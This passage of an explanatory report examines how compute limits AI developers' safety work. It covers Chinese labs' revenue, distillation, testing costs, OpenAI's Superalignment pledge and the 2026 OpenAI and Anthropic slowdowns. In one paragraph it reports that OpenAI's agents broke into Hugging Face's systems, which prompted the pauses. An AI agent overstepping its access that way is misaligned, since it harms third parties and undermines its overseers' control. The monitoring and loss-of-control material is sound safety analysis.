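Developers pay for compute with sales revenue and investors' money. Epoch AI's October 2026 study of how Chinese AI companies make money found that six of them together earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The table gives the individual estimates from 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, a Chinese summary of the study. Each figure is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year.

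| Company | Annualised AI revenue, about September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The smaller figures are uncertain. Rhodium put DeepSeek's revenue at only $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly count sales of access to the companies' models and omit their other AI business.

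Chinese developers also keep a smaller share of their revenue. Rhodium estimated a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service) of about 65% for Anthropic, 26% for Z.ai and 18% for MiniMax. At those margins, Anthropic has about $42 billion a year left for research and other costs, and Z.ai has about $470 million. Anthropic's revenue is 36 times Z.ai's, but it has 90 times as much left for these costs.

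Low prices explain part of the difference, and publishing model weights makes prices hard to raise. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026, offering it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and publishing its weights the same day. Within a day, 12 other companies were selling access to the model. By 15 September there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Z.ai. Total use of the model grew by 17% over those 20 days, but Z.ai's share fell from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

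Raising capital became much easier in 2026. According to Rhodium, Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) from private investors and share sales. That is just over half of the $50 billion OpenAI committed to compute for 2026, but many times what Z.ai and MiniMax spent on compute in 2025. The supply of chips may now limit these start-ups more than money does.

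Money also buys more labor in China. AI engineers there earn about $57,000 a year on average, according to Fortune (2026). Top developers pay more. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' salaries at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Lower salaries would make some safety work, such as red-teaming by its own staff, cheaper for a Chinese developer, but they don't lower the price of Nvidia chips.

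### Customer demand

Inference can use up the chips a developer does obtain. Lin said his team was "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which took the vast majority of its compute. He said OpenAI and others, by contrast, were putting massive resources into next-generation research.

This makes the gap in research compute wider than the gap in total compute. Suppose a developer has a tenth of OpenAI's compute and uses 80% of it for customers and the rest for research, while OpenAI splits its own evenly between the two, as it did in 2025. The smaller developer then has a twenty-fifth of OpenAI's research compute.

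Many of those customers pay nothing. Alibaba's chatbot has about 170 million monthly users and ByteDance's has 380 million. In the first nine months of 2025, only about 6% of the users of MiniMax's consumer apps paid, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7%. OpenAI also spent $3.9 billion a year on answering free users, but it has far more revenue to cover the cost.

Lin's account does not fit every Chinese developer. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek uses over 70% of its compute for training models, and Z.ai and MiniMax spent most of their 2025 compute budgets on research and development. A start-up with few customers can use nearly all its chips for research, whereas Alibaba has to keep services running for millions of people. The start-ups may be moving towards Alibaba's position as they grow; Z.ai's annualised revenue rose more than twentyfold between January and August 2026. Other companies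 that host open-weight models take on some of the work of serving users, but they also collect the revenue from it.

### Start-ups, technology groups and non-profits

Export controls and the weaknesses of Chinese chips affect all developers in China, but other constraints depend on the type of organisation.

Start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have mostly rented their compute, often from Alibaba or ByteDance, which compete with them. Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot were advertising jobs buying, building or running data centres, which suggests that these companies want more capacity of their own.

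Large technology groups such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent already own data centres and can pay for AI with revenue from advertising, shopping or cloud services. They have more compute than the start-ups but also more users. Their spending has strained their finances. The combined free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later.

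Mistral, a French start-up, can buy Nvidia's best chips, so money limits it more than export controls do. It has less revenue than the leading labs and no parent company with many data centres. Epoch AI's chip estimates do not cover Mistral, and it is uncertain exactly how much less compute it has than the leading labs.

Ai2, an American non-profit that develops the Olmo models, has the same access to chips as any U.S. company. It has no large business selling AI, so its compute depends mainly on donations, grants and partnerships, but it also has few customers competing for its chips. Mistral and Ai2 show that a developer can fall far behind in compute without export controls, so lifting the controls on China would not by itself bring its start-ups level with OpenAI.

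### Keeping up with less compute

Developers with less compute have stayed closer to the leaders in capability than one would expect from their budgets. Epoch AI examined three possible explanations: inventing better methods, copying other developers' methods, and distillation. A method closes the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold.

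A shortage of compute gives smaller developers a reason to invent efficient methods. Many Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the model's parameters for each token and so needs less compute to run. DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the work of relating each word to the rest of a long text, and Z.ai has adopted it. Alibaba and Moonshot store their models' parameters as less precise numbers, which take up less memory.

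Epoch AI doubted that new methods favour smaller developers overall. Testing whether a new method works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some methods bring larger gains in larger models. The leading labs also pay more for talent. OpenAI and Google developed many of the field's main advances, including the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Developers can copy an advance faster than they could have invented it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its estimate for o1 is ten times as high, but speculative.

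Copying a rival's methods takes time. A developer that learned the full method on the day of a rival's release might still need three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving. The leading labs can copy too, and open-weight models with detailed technical reports make this easy. Epoch AI concluded that copying was unlikely to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

### Distillation

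Distillation helps smaller developers more clearly, because they train on the answers of a model that another company has already paid to create. The table shows how much ability was transferred when R1 was distilled into smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, as measured by scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
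|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to train the 32-billion-parameter model based on Qwen. At six operations per parameter per token, that training takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 860 hours on one H100 at 25% utilisation. At $2 an hour, it costs about $1,700. This excludes the cost of pretraining Qwen and generating R1's answers.

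Those savings apply to narrow skills, and Epoch AI's evidence for savings in broad ability is weaker. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method. Epoch AI guessed that distillation could reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If the saving were fourfold, a developer with a tenth of a leading lab's compute would compete as if it had 40%.

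Distilled models may do well on benchmarks but worse on other tasks, especially recalling facts. The smaller developer usually still needs to do its own reinforcement learning to produce strong reasoning on varied tasks. The owner of the stronger model can also refuse to sell access to it.

In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI calculated that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times the amount needed in the R1 example. Chan told Congress that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide their origin.

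The accusation relies on Anthropic's own attribution of the accounts to the three companies. Heavy use of Claude by a Chinese lab would not prove the accusation, because Lambert found that nearly all the Chinese AI developers he met used Claude to write software, although Anthropic nominally bars users in China. Chan thought the campaigns were serious but did not fully explain China's progress, since Chinese labs had also published original research that American researchers respected.

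### Whether safeguards carry over

A distilled model learns from another model's answers. If a developer collects only solutions to mathematics and programming problems, the new model gets many examples of skilled work and almost none of refusing a dangerous request. A developer could also collect refusals, but one that wanted only skills would probably discard them as failed answers.

Training a model on Claude's answers cannot copy Anthropic's filters meant to block help with weapons or its monitoring of users' accounts, because both are separate from the answers. The developer of the distilled model would have to build its own filters and pay to run them, and once it published the weights, other people could run the model without the filters.

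This reasoning suggests that skills transfer more readily than safeguards, but it is not a measurement. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on a stronger model's answers and one on equally useful answers from people, and compare how often each refused harmful requests.

The available comparisons are less direct. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a gap in safety between open-weight models and the leading closed ones. Such a gap would appear if distillation copied skills without safeguards, but also if the developers had done less safety training or users had removed the safeguards from published weights.

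### A few months behind, with nearly the same tests to run

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Lambert put Chinese models three to nine months behind the U.S. frontier. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, warned in January that the true gap might be widening, because U.S. companies have many unreleased models.

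The lag in cyber capabilities matters most for dangerous-capability evaluations. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. On short cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

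Epoch AI later found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing. CAISI, the U.S. government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed U.S. models.

A developer that trails by this much can skip few safety tests. If GLM-5.2 can attack computer systems about as well as Opus 4.5 or 4.6, Z.ai has to investigate most of the same dangers that Anthropic did when it released those models. It can leave out some tests designed for the newest models, but only for a few months. In April 2026, AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model would reach the same level between August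 and November.

Because much of the cost of these tests is fixed, a smaller developer must spend nearly as much on them out of a much smaller budget. A $25 million testing programme would take 0.5% of OpenAI's 2024 research budget, but 5% of a budget a tenth that size. If Z.ai skipped a fifth of the tests because its model is a few months behind, the share of its budget spent on testing would fall from about 12% to about 9%, which is still more than 18 times OpenAI's share.

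## What the leading U.S. labs have disclosed about compute for safety

A leading lab has the resources to do far more safety work than testing, but how much it does depends on how its managers allocate its chips. In 2023, OpenAI promised a specific amount of compute to a safety team. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their training for safety reasons, but much of what they disclosed was about time and staff, which are hard to convert into a share of compute.

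### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling future AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended). OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit later that year, OpenAI specified that this meant compute secured by June 2023. It said the team would try to build an automated alignment researcher with nearly human ability, then use a large amount of compute to scale up that researcher's work.

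The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, so it did not grow with later purchases. If a company's compute grows by a factor of g each year, an amount that starts at 20% of the total makes up this share after t years:

share = 20% ÷ gᵗ

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. At that rate, a fixed amount of compute that starts as 20% of the total would fall to 5% after one year and 1.25% after two.

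OpenAI also left the timing open. It never explained how to calculate the 20%, according to a person familiar with the team cited in Fortune's investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. The table shows the team's share of OpenAI's total compute under each version, if that total quadrupled every year.

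| Year of the pledge | Total compute (mid-2023 = 1) | 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% each year | 1% for three years, then 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Second | 4 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| Third | 16 | 1.25% | 0.31% | 0.06% |
| Fourth | 64 | 0.31% | 0.08% | 0.27% |

Over all four years, the most generous version comes to 0.9% of OpenAI's compute and the other two to 0.2%. Epoch AI's estimate of fourfold growth covers only 2025, and growth in the other years may have been slower. If compute only doubled each year, the most generous version would come to 5.3% and the others to 1.3%. These figures are also uncertain because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

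Superalignment's task was to prepare for much stronger models, and experiments on a lab's newest model need more compute as the models grow. A shrinking share of the lab's compute could therefore limit Superalignment's research, though it would not harm a team whose experiments need a fixed number of chips.

Even a small share of a leading lab's compute is a lot for a developer with fewer resources. At the end of 2025, 1.25% of OpenAI's compute was about 22,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Z.ai could have rented with its entire compute spending that year.

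### What the Superalignment team received

Kahn reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never come close to giving the Superalignment team 20% of its mid-2023 compute, citing about six people familiar with the team. The team received its chips through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could request "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about these refusals, and Kahn's sources said Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

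The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One source said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team, which had about 25 people. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

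Leike's statement supports part of Kahn's account but gives no figures. The other sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI if they criticised the company. The sources agreed that the team received far less than 20%. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. But another said that the team had struggled from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

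Whether OpenAI broke its promise in the first ten months depends on when it had planned to provide the compute. If it had planned to provide most of it in the fourth year, the team was due only 1% or 2% in the first. The team could not receive the rest after OpenAI disbanded it, although OpenAI could have given that compute to other people doing the same work.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company needed to raise its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models in development more than theoretical methods for controlling future ones. This shift from safety research towards evaluations could lower the share of compute that goes to safety without any decline in the testing of released models, since much of what testing requires is staff time.

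Altman also said in a New Yorker profile that his "vibes" did not fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. If safety researchers and management disagreed about which research was worth doing, buying more chips would not have been enough to get the team its compute.

### Who divides the compute at OpenAI

In a September 2026 podcast interview, Brockman called the allocation of compute "the hardest problem" at OpenAI, according to Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026). He said that he tries to do as little of the allocating as possible, and that "Mark or Jakob", probably Mark Chen, the head of research, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, make the decisions about research compute.

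If so, the people who divide research compute are also responsible for producing stronger models. The same was true in 2024, when the vice president of research told the Superalignment team it would not get more chips. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win it compute. A written rule would have made the team less dependent on him, but the pledge was too vague to settle a dispute over a quarter's budget.

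Research leaders can also favour safety. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026).

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI began to slow down after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, which it later restored with restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It also stopped running its strongest models on research machines wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume.

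OpenAI tightened the restrictions on 7 August, when it found early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber attacks under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Astra could then run only in more secure environments. By 18 August, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs had not yet moved, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first.

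Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that it was "a good time to slow down" and that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute", in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described this as a shift of resources towards safety. "A lot" could mean 2% of OpenAI's compute or 20%, since either would be an enormous number of chips.

OpenAI later reported that in the week after the 7 August restrictions, the number of chips running models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the number running other models rose by 17.2%. That increase made up for about 85% of the fall.

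These percentages make it possible to estimate how much compute the restrictions left unused. Let A be the compute that Astra used before the restrictions and B the compute that other models used. Then:

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra had therefore been using about a quarter of the compute in the measured workloads. Its compute use fell by 59.2%, and other models made up for all but 15% of that drop, leaving a net fall of about 2% of the total. The restrictions held back one family of models but left nearly all the chips in use.

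OpenAI's figures divide the compute by model and don't separate safety experiments from ordinary capability research. The chips that moved to other models may have run both. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, when the company began tracking them. So the restrictions did not reduce the overall number of experiments, even if they delayed important ones.

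The slowdown continued into the autumn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company was pacing its work in part by pausing internal training and holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had begun to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and to use safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It had also made each model pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. The company acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

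By then OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its frontier models with tools. The cost of this monitoring will grow as AI agents do more of the research. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. If all of it carried the estimated 20% monitoring overhead, monitoring would add about $120 a day.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic reacted later than OpenAI. In August 2026 it saw no need to pause, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident or concern had led to the decision, and that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic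 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams working on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

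Much of the new work concerned security. Anthropic had set up highly restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models, to make it harder for hackers to steal their trained parameters. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems and was replacing some outside software with its own. Better security stops a thief from running a model without its safeguards, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets, so this spending, like preference training, would count entirely as safety only under a broad definition.

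Amodei wrote in the notes to his essay that smaller experiments would continue during the delay and make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

### What a delay costs

The compute cost of a delay depends heavily on what the chips do in the meantime, as a rough calculation shows. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic pays about $4.6 billion for six weeks of compute and infrastructure. If the postponed pretraining run would have used a tenth of that capacity, leaving those chips idle for six weeks would waste about $460 million. If other work took up 85% of those chips' capacity, as at OpenAI in August, the waste would be about $70 million. The one-tenth share is an assumption,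 and Anthropic may have found uses for all the chips.

The greater loss is probably time. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading U.S. companies, and he put the usual gap between U.S. and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If rivals kept working at full speed, a six-week delay would erase nearly half of a three-month lead over another U.S. lab, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over a Chinese one. Some of that loss may be temporary, since smaller experiments can continue and better security may prevent longer interruptions later.

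Rivals might also slow down. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company could pace its development, perhaps together with other labs, but that some labs might refuse, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). If every leading lab took the same delay, their order would not change, but developers with fewer resources would have time to catch up.

Anthropic was well placed to afford the delay. Ortutay reported that the company had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement.

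### A third of research budgets

In 2024, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Their proposal, which Gan cites in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, is one standard for judging what the labs spend. In Gan's reference case, safety receives 5 of the 55 percentage points that go to research, or about 9%.

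The amount of compute safety would need to reach one third of research compute depends on where the extra compute comes from. If it all comes from capability research, total research stays at 55% of the lab's compute, and safety would need 18.3%. If it all comes from serving customers, total research grows along with safety, and safety would need 25% of the lab's compute, out of a research total of 75%.

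| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's reference case | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| One third, with capability research paying | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% |
| One third, with customers paying | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, taking the compute for safety from capability research would slow that research by about 14%. Taking it from customers instead would not slow capability research, but customers would lose almost half their compute.

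The comparison is approximate because the proposal covers whole budgets, which include salaries, and because "ethical use" is broader than safety research. It also gives some idea of how ambitious OpenAI's pledge sounded in 2023. A lab that permanently devoted 20% of all its compute to safety would have met the one-third standard if it used no more than 60% of its compute for research.

If every developer spent the same share of its research compute budget on safety, the gap between them would remain. A third of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute is about $1.7 billion, while a third of Z.ai's is $72 million. The smaller sum would pay for the $25 million testing programme nearly three times.

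### Whether customers or researchers should give up compute

Gan examines which use of compute a regulator should cut to make more available for safety research. In his scenario, AI progresses in 18 months from automating programmers' work to outperforming top human experts at everything. People could permanently lose control of AI at any point in this period. Gan divides this risk into two parts, both of which safety knowledge reduces. One part builds up every month that a dangerous model exists, and the other comes from each increase in capability, however quickly it happens.

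Taking compute from customers gives them less service but doesn't change the pace of AI progress. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability but also means living longer with models that are already dangerous. Customers lose in this case too, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once AI reaches the final level.

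The cheaper choice therefore depends on how many of those chips could serve customers immediately. In the baseline calculation, taking compute from customers is cheaper if they would receive more than 63.5% of all compute after the 18 months. Customers start with 45%, and the end of capability research frees another 50%, so they would pass that threshold if they could use more than about 37% of the freed compute. If they could use less, capability research should give up compute as well.

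Anthropic's prospectus contains evidence for both possibilities. The company said that it can move compute between uses and that demand had historically exceeded capacity. It also warned that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

Gan assumes that a regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive over the 18 months, equal to about two months of average service. Within this limit, devoting more compute to safety early works best, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk in every later month and customers lose less by giving up compute while the models are weaker. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in the main scenario, or from 25% to 14% in a more optimistic one. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the probability in the main scenario by less than one additional percentage point.

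Gan's answer changes if the regulator accepts a larger loss of service. The less compute customers have left, the more each further cut hurts them. At a limit of 34.5%, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less, no matter how many of the freed chips customers could use.

The answer also changes for a lab that devotes more than about 64% of its compute to capability research, because such a lab slows down less when it gives up a given amount. Gan notes that at least 73% of one lab's compute spending in its 2026 accounts went to uses other than serving paying customers, which matches the calculation from Anthropic's prospectus. He concludes that a lab with those accounts would lose less by taking compute from capability research.

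That conclusion depends on counting all compute not used to serve paying customers as capability research. The 73% would also include Anthropic's safety research and its employees' use of Claude for other work. If these took more than nine percentage points of the total, the share for capability research would be below 64%. Safety research at the level Bengio and Hinton propose would be enough on its own. The published breakdown is therefore too coarse to show whether Anthropic should take compute for extra safety research from paying customers or from capability research.

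The probabilities depend on the same risk judgments and learning assumptions as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The funding comparison depends less on them, and the threshold is the same whether the initial risk is 75% or 25%. The model accounts for rivals only by limiting how long any advance can be delayed, with a limit of 12 months in the main scenario. A real lab deciding whether to cut its own capability research would have to guess how its competitors would respond.

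### Turning the disclosures into a safety share

The statements by OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things, and each would need more information before anyone could calculate a safety share from it.

| Disclosure | Information that would complete it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its mid-2023 compute | The size of that compute and the amount the team used each year |
| OpenAI's monitoring overhead of roughly 20% | The fraction of all its compute that it monitors |
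| OpenAI's shift of chips from Astra to other models | The purpose of the work that the other models did |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | The work that replaced pretraining on the same chips |
| Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees | The compute those employees use before and after the move |

A lab could avoid most of these difficulties by reporting how many chip-hours its safety training, evaluations, monitoring and safety research each used in a year, alongside its total. Separate figures would let readers apply either a narrow or a broad definition of safety work. The figures would have to cover compute that teams actually used, because the Superalignment team's experience shows that the compute a team is allocated can differ greatly from what it was promised. If the lab also reported how many chip requests it refused from safety teams and from other teams, readers could see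 whether a shortage affected safety work more than other work.

Outsiders would still need a way to check the numbers, since a company could raise its reported safety share by relabelling projects. Amodei has called for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. These evaluators could compare a lab's published figures with its internal records of who used which chips, and ask the researchers what the experiments were for.

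## Estimates of the safety share from staff, publications and grants

No leading lab publishes the chip-hours it uses for safety work, so outsiders count what they can see, mainly employees, publications and grants. None of these counts measures compute, since a team of ten may need almost no chips to write safety policies but thousands to train models. The counts give a rough idea of how much effort goes into safety, but most cover only the largest American companies.

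### Safety staff at four labs

An estimated 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in March 2026, about 3.4% of the labs' more than 11,000 employees (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). Anthropic had 119 of the 373. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, got the estimate from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, after the labs declined to give her staff figures.

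Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work, including aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from worsening users' mental health. According to the column in Mint, the firm searched broadly and considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for finding flaws).

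OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none gave a figure of its own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply.

The objection is reasonable, because a search of public profiles cannot detect an engineer who spends two days a week on safety. But bug bounty participants and temporary fellows may have inflated the count. For safety staff to make up 10% of the four workforces, there would have to be about 1,100 of them, and Glass.ai would have missed two-thirds. The count therefore supports the claim that full-time safety staff are a small minority at these companies, but it is too rough to show whether their share is 3% or 6%.

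The total of 11,000 is also a poor basis for comparison because it includes people who do no research. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings over about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If a lab with 1,500 employees, 100 of them in safety, hired 1,000 salespeople, its safety share would fall from 6.7% to 4% even though its safety teams hadn't shrunk. Research and engineering staff would be a better basis. If they made up half of the 11,000, the safety share would be 6.8%.

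Staff numbers can also change quickly. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the OpenAI employees who had focused on the safety of human-level AI had left. Anthropic's numbers have since risen. In November 2026, the company announced a transfer of roughly 100 people, which would increase Glass.ai's count of 119 by about 84%.

Olson also pointed out that the constitution, an 84-page document on how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, had one main author, which she took as a sign of low investment. But another of her examples weakens that argument. At DeepMind, a core team of about a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize. A small team can do important work, especially if it has enough compute. A staff count also leaves out the chips needed to train a model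 to follow the constitution.

Glass.ai did not cover any developer with much less compute than the leading labs. Its method would be hard to apply to Chinese companies, since few of their employees use LinkedIn. At a small developer with 500 employees, a similar share of 3.4% would be only 17 people, who would have to handle safety training, evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring between them.

### The share of publications about safety

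Another approach is to count what labs publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) did this for three companies, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A program collected the titles and dates, and one of Google's Gemini models estimated from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety work if its safety probability rounded up to one. A curve fitted for each company then showed how the safety share changed over time.

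Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. It fell at Anthropic, and the author called this "very robust downwards trend" the biggest surprise in the data. The trend contradicts a ranking that the author describes as common among people who work on AI safety: Anthropic first; then DeepMind, OpenAI and the start-up Thinking Machines; then Mistral, Meta and xAI; and last Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The author could test only the top of that ranking because there were no similarly convenient lists of publications to be found for the other companies.

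The author acknowledged that Anthropic's share of safety research might not have changed, and that the teams behind products such as Claude Code, its programming assistant, might have become more vocal. The author still concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023. The count left out a separate website where Anthropic publishes many of its alignment posts, so it probably understates the company's safety share. If a company's main blog had 30 posts, 10 of them on safety, the safety share would be 33%. Adding 15 safety posts from a second site would raise it to 56%.

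The samples are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts over five years average about 17 a year. If half of a lab's work concerned safety and each post were a random draw from that work, the safety share in a sample of 17 would typically vary by up to 24 percentage points either way. Classifying posts by title alone adds more error.

A larger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that labs publish some kinds of work more readily than others. Let S be the number of safety projects at a lab and C the number of other projects, and let a and b be the fractions of each that it publishes. Then:

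published safety share = (a × S) ÷ (a × S + b × C)

A lab with 10 safety projects and 90 others might publish 80% of its safety work and 20% of the rest. Safety would then make up 10% of its projects but 31% of its publications. If the lab cut publication of its other work to 10%, safety would rise to 47% of its publications, although the research had not changed. Safety's rising share of OpenAI's publications could come from more safety research or from more secrecy about everything else.

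The bias differs between companies. DeepMind's safety share is lowered by its many scientific publications that have little to do with chatbots, such as its research on proteins. The author also knew safety researchers at DeepMind who reported more trouble getting resources or permission to publish than researchers elsewhere did. If that is typical, DeepMind's published share understates its safety work. But DeepMind's index lists ordinary papers, while the other two companies choose what to put on their blogs, so the author thought DeepMind's share was closer to the true division of researchers' time.

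The publication count is therefore a better measure of what each company chooses to present to the public than of how it divides its resources. The author recommended the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as a much better version of the exercise. The latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, but the index grades companies' practices and does not calculate a safety share.

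### Safety papers and citations

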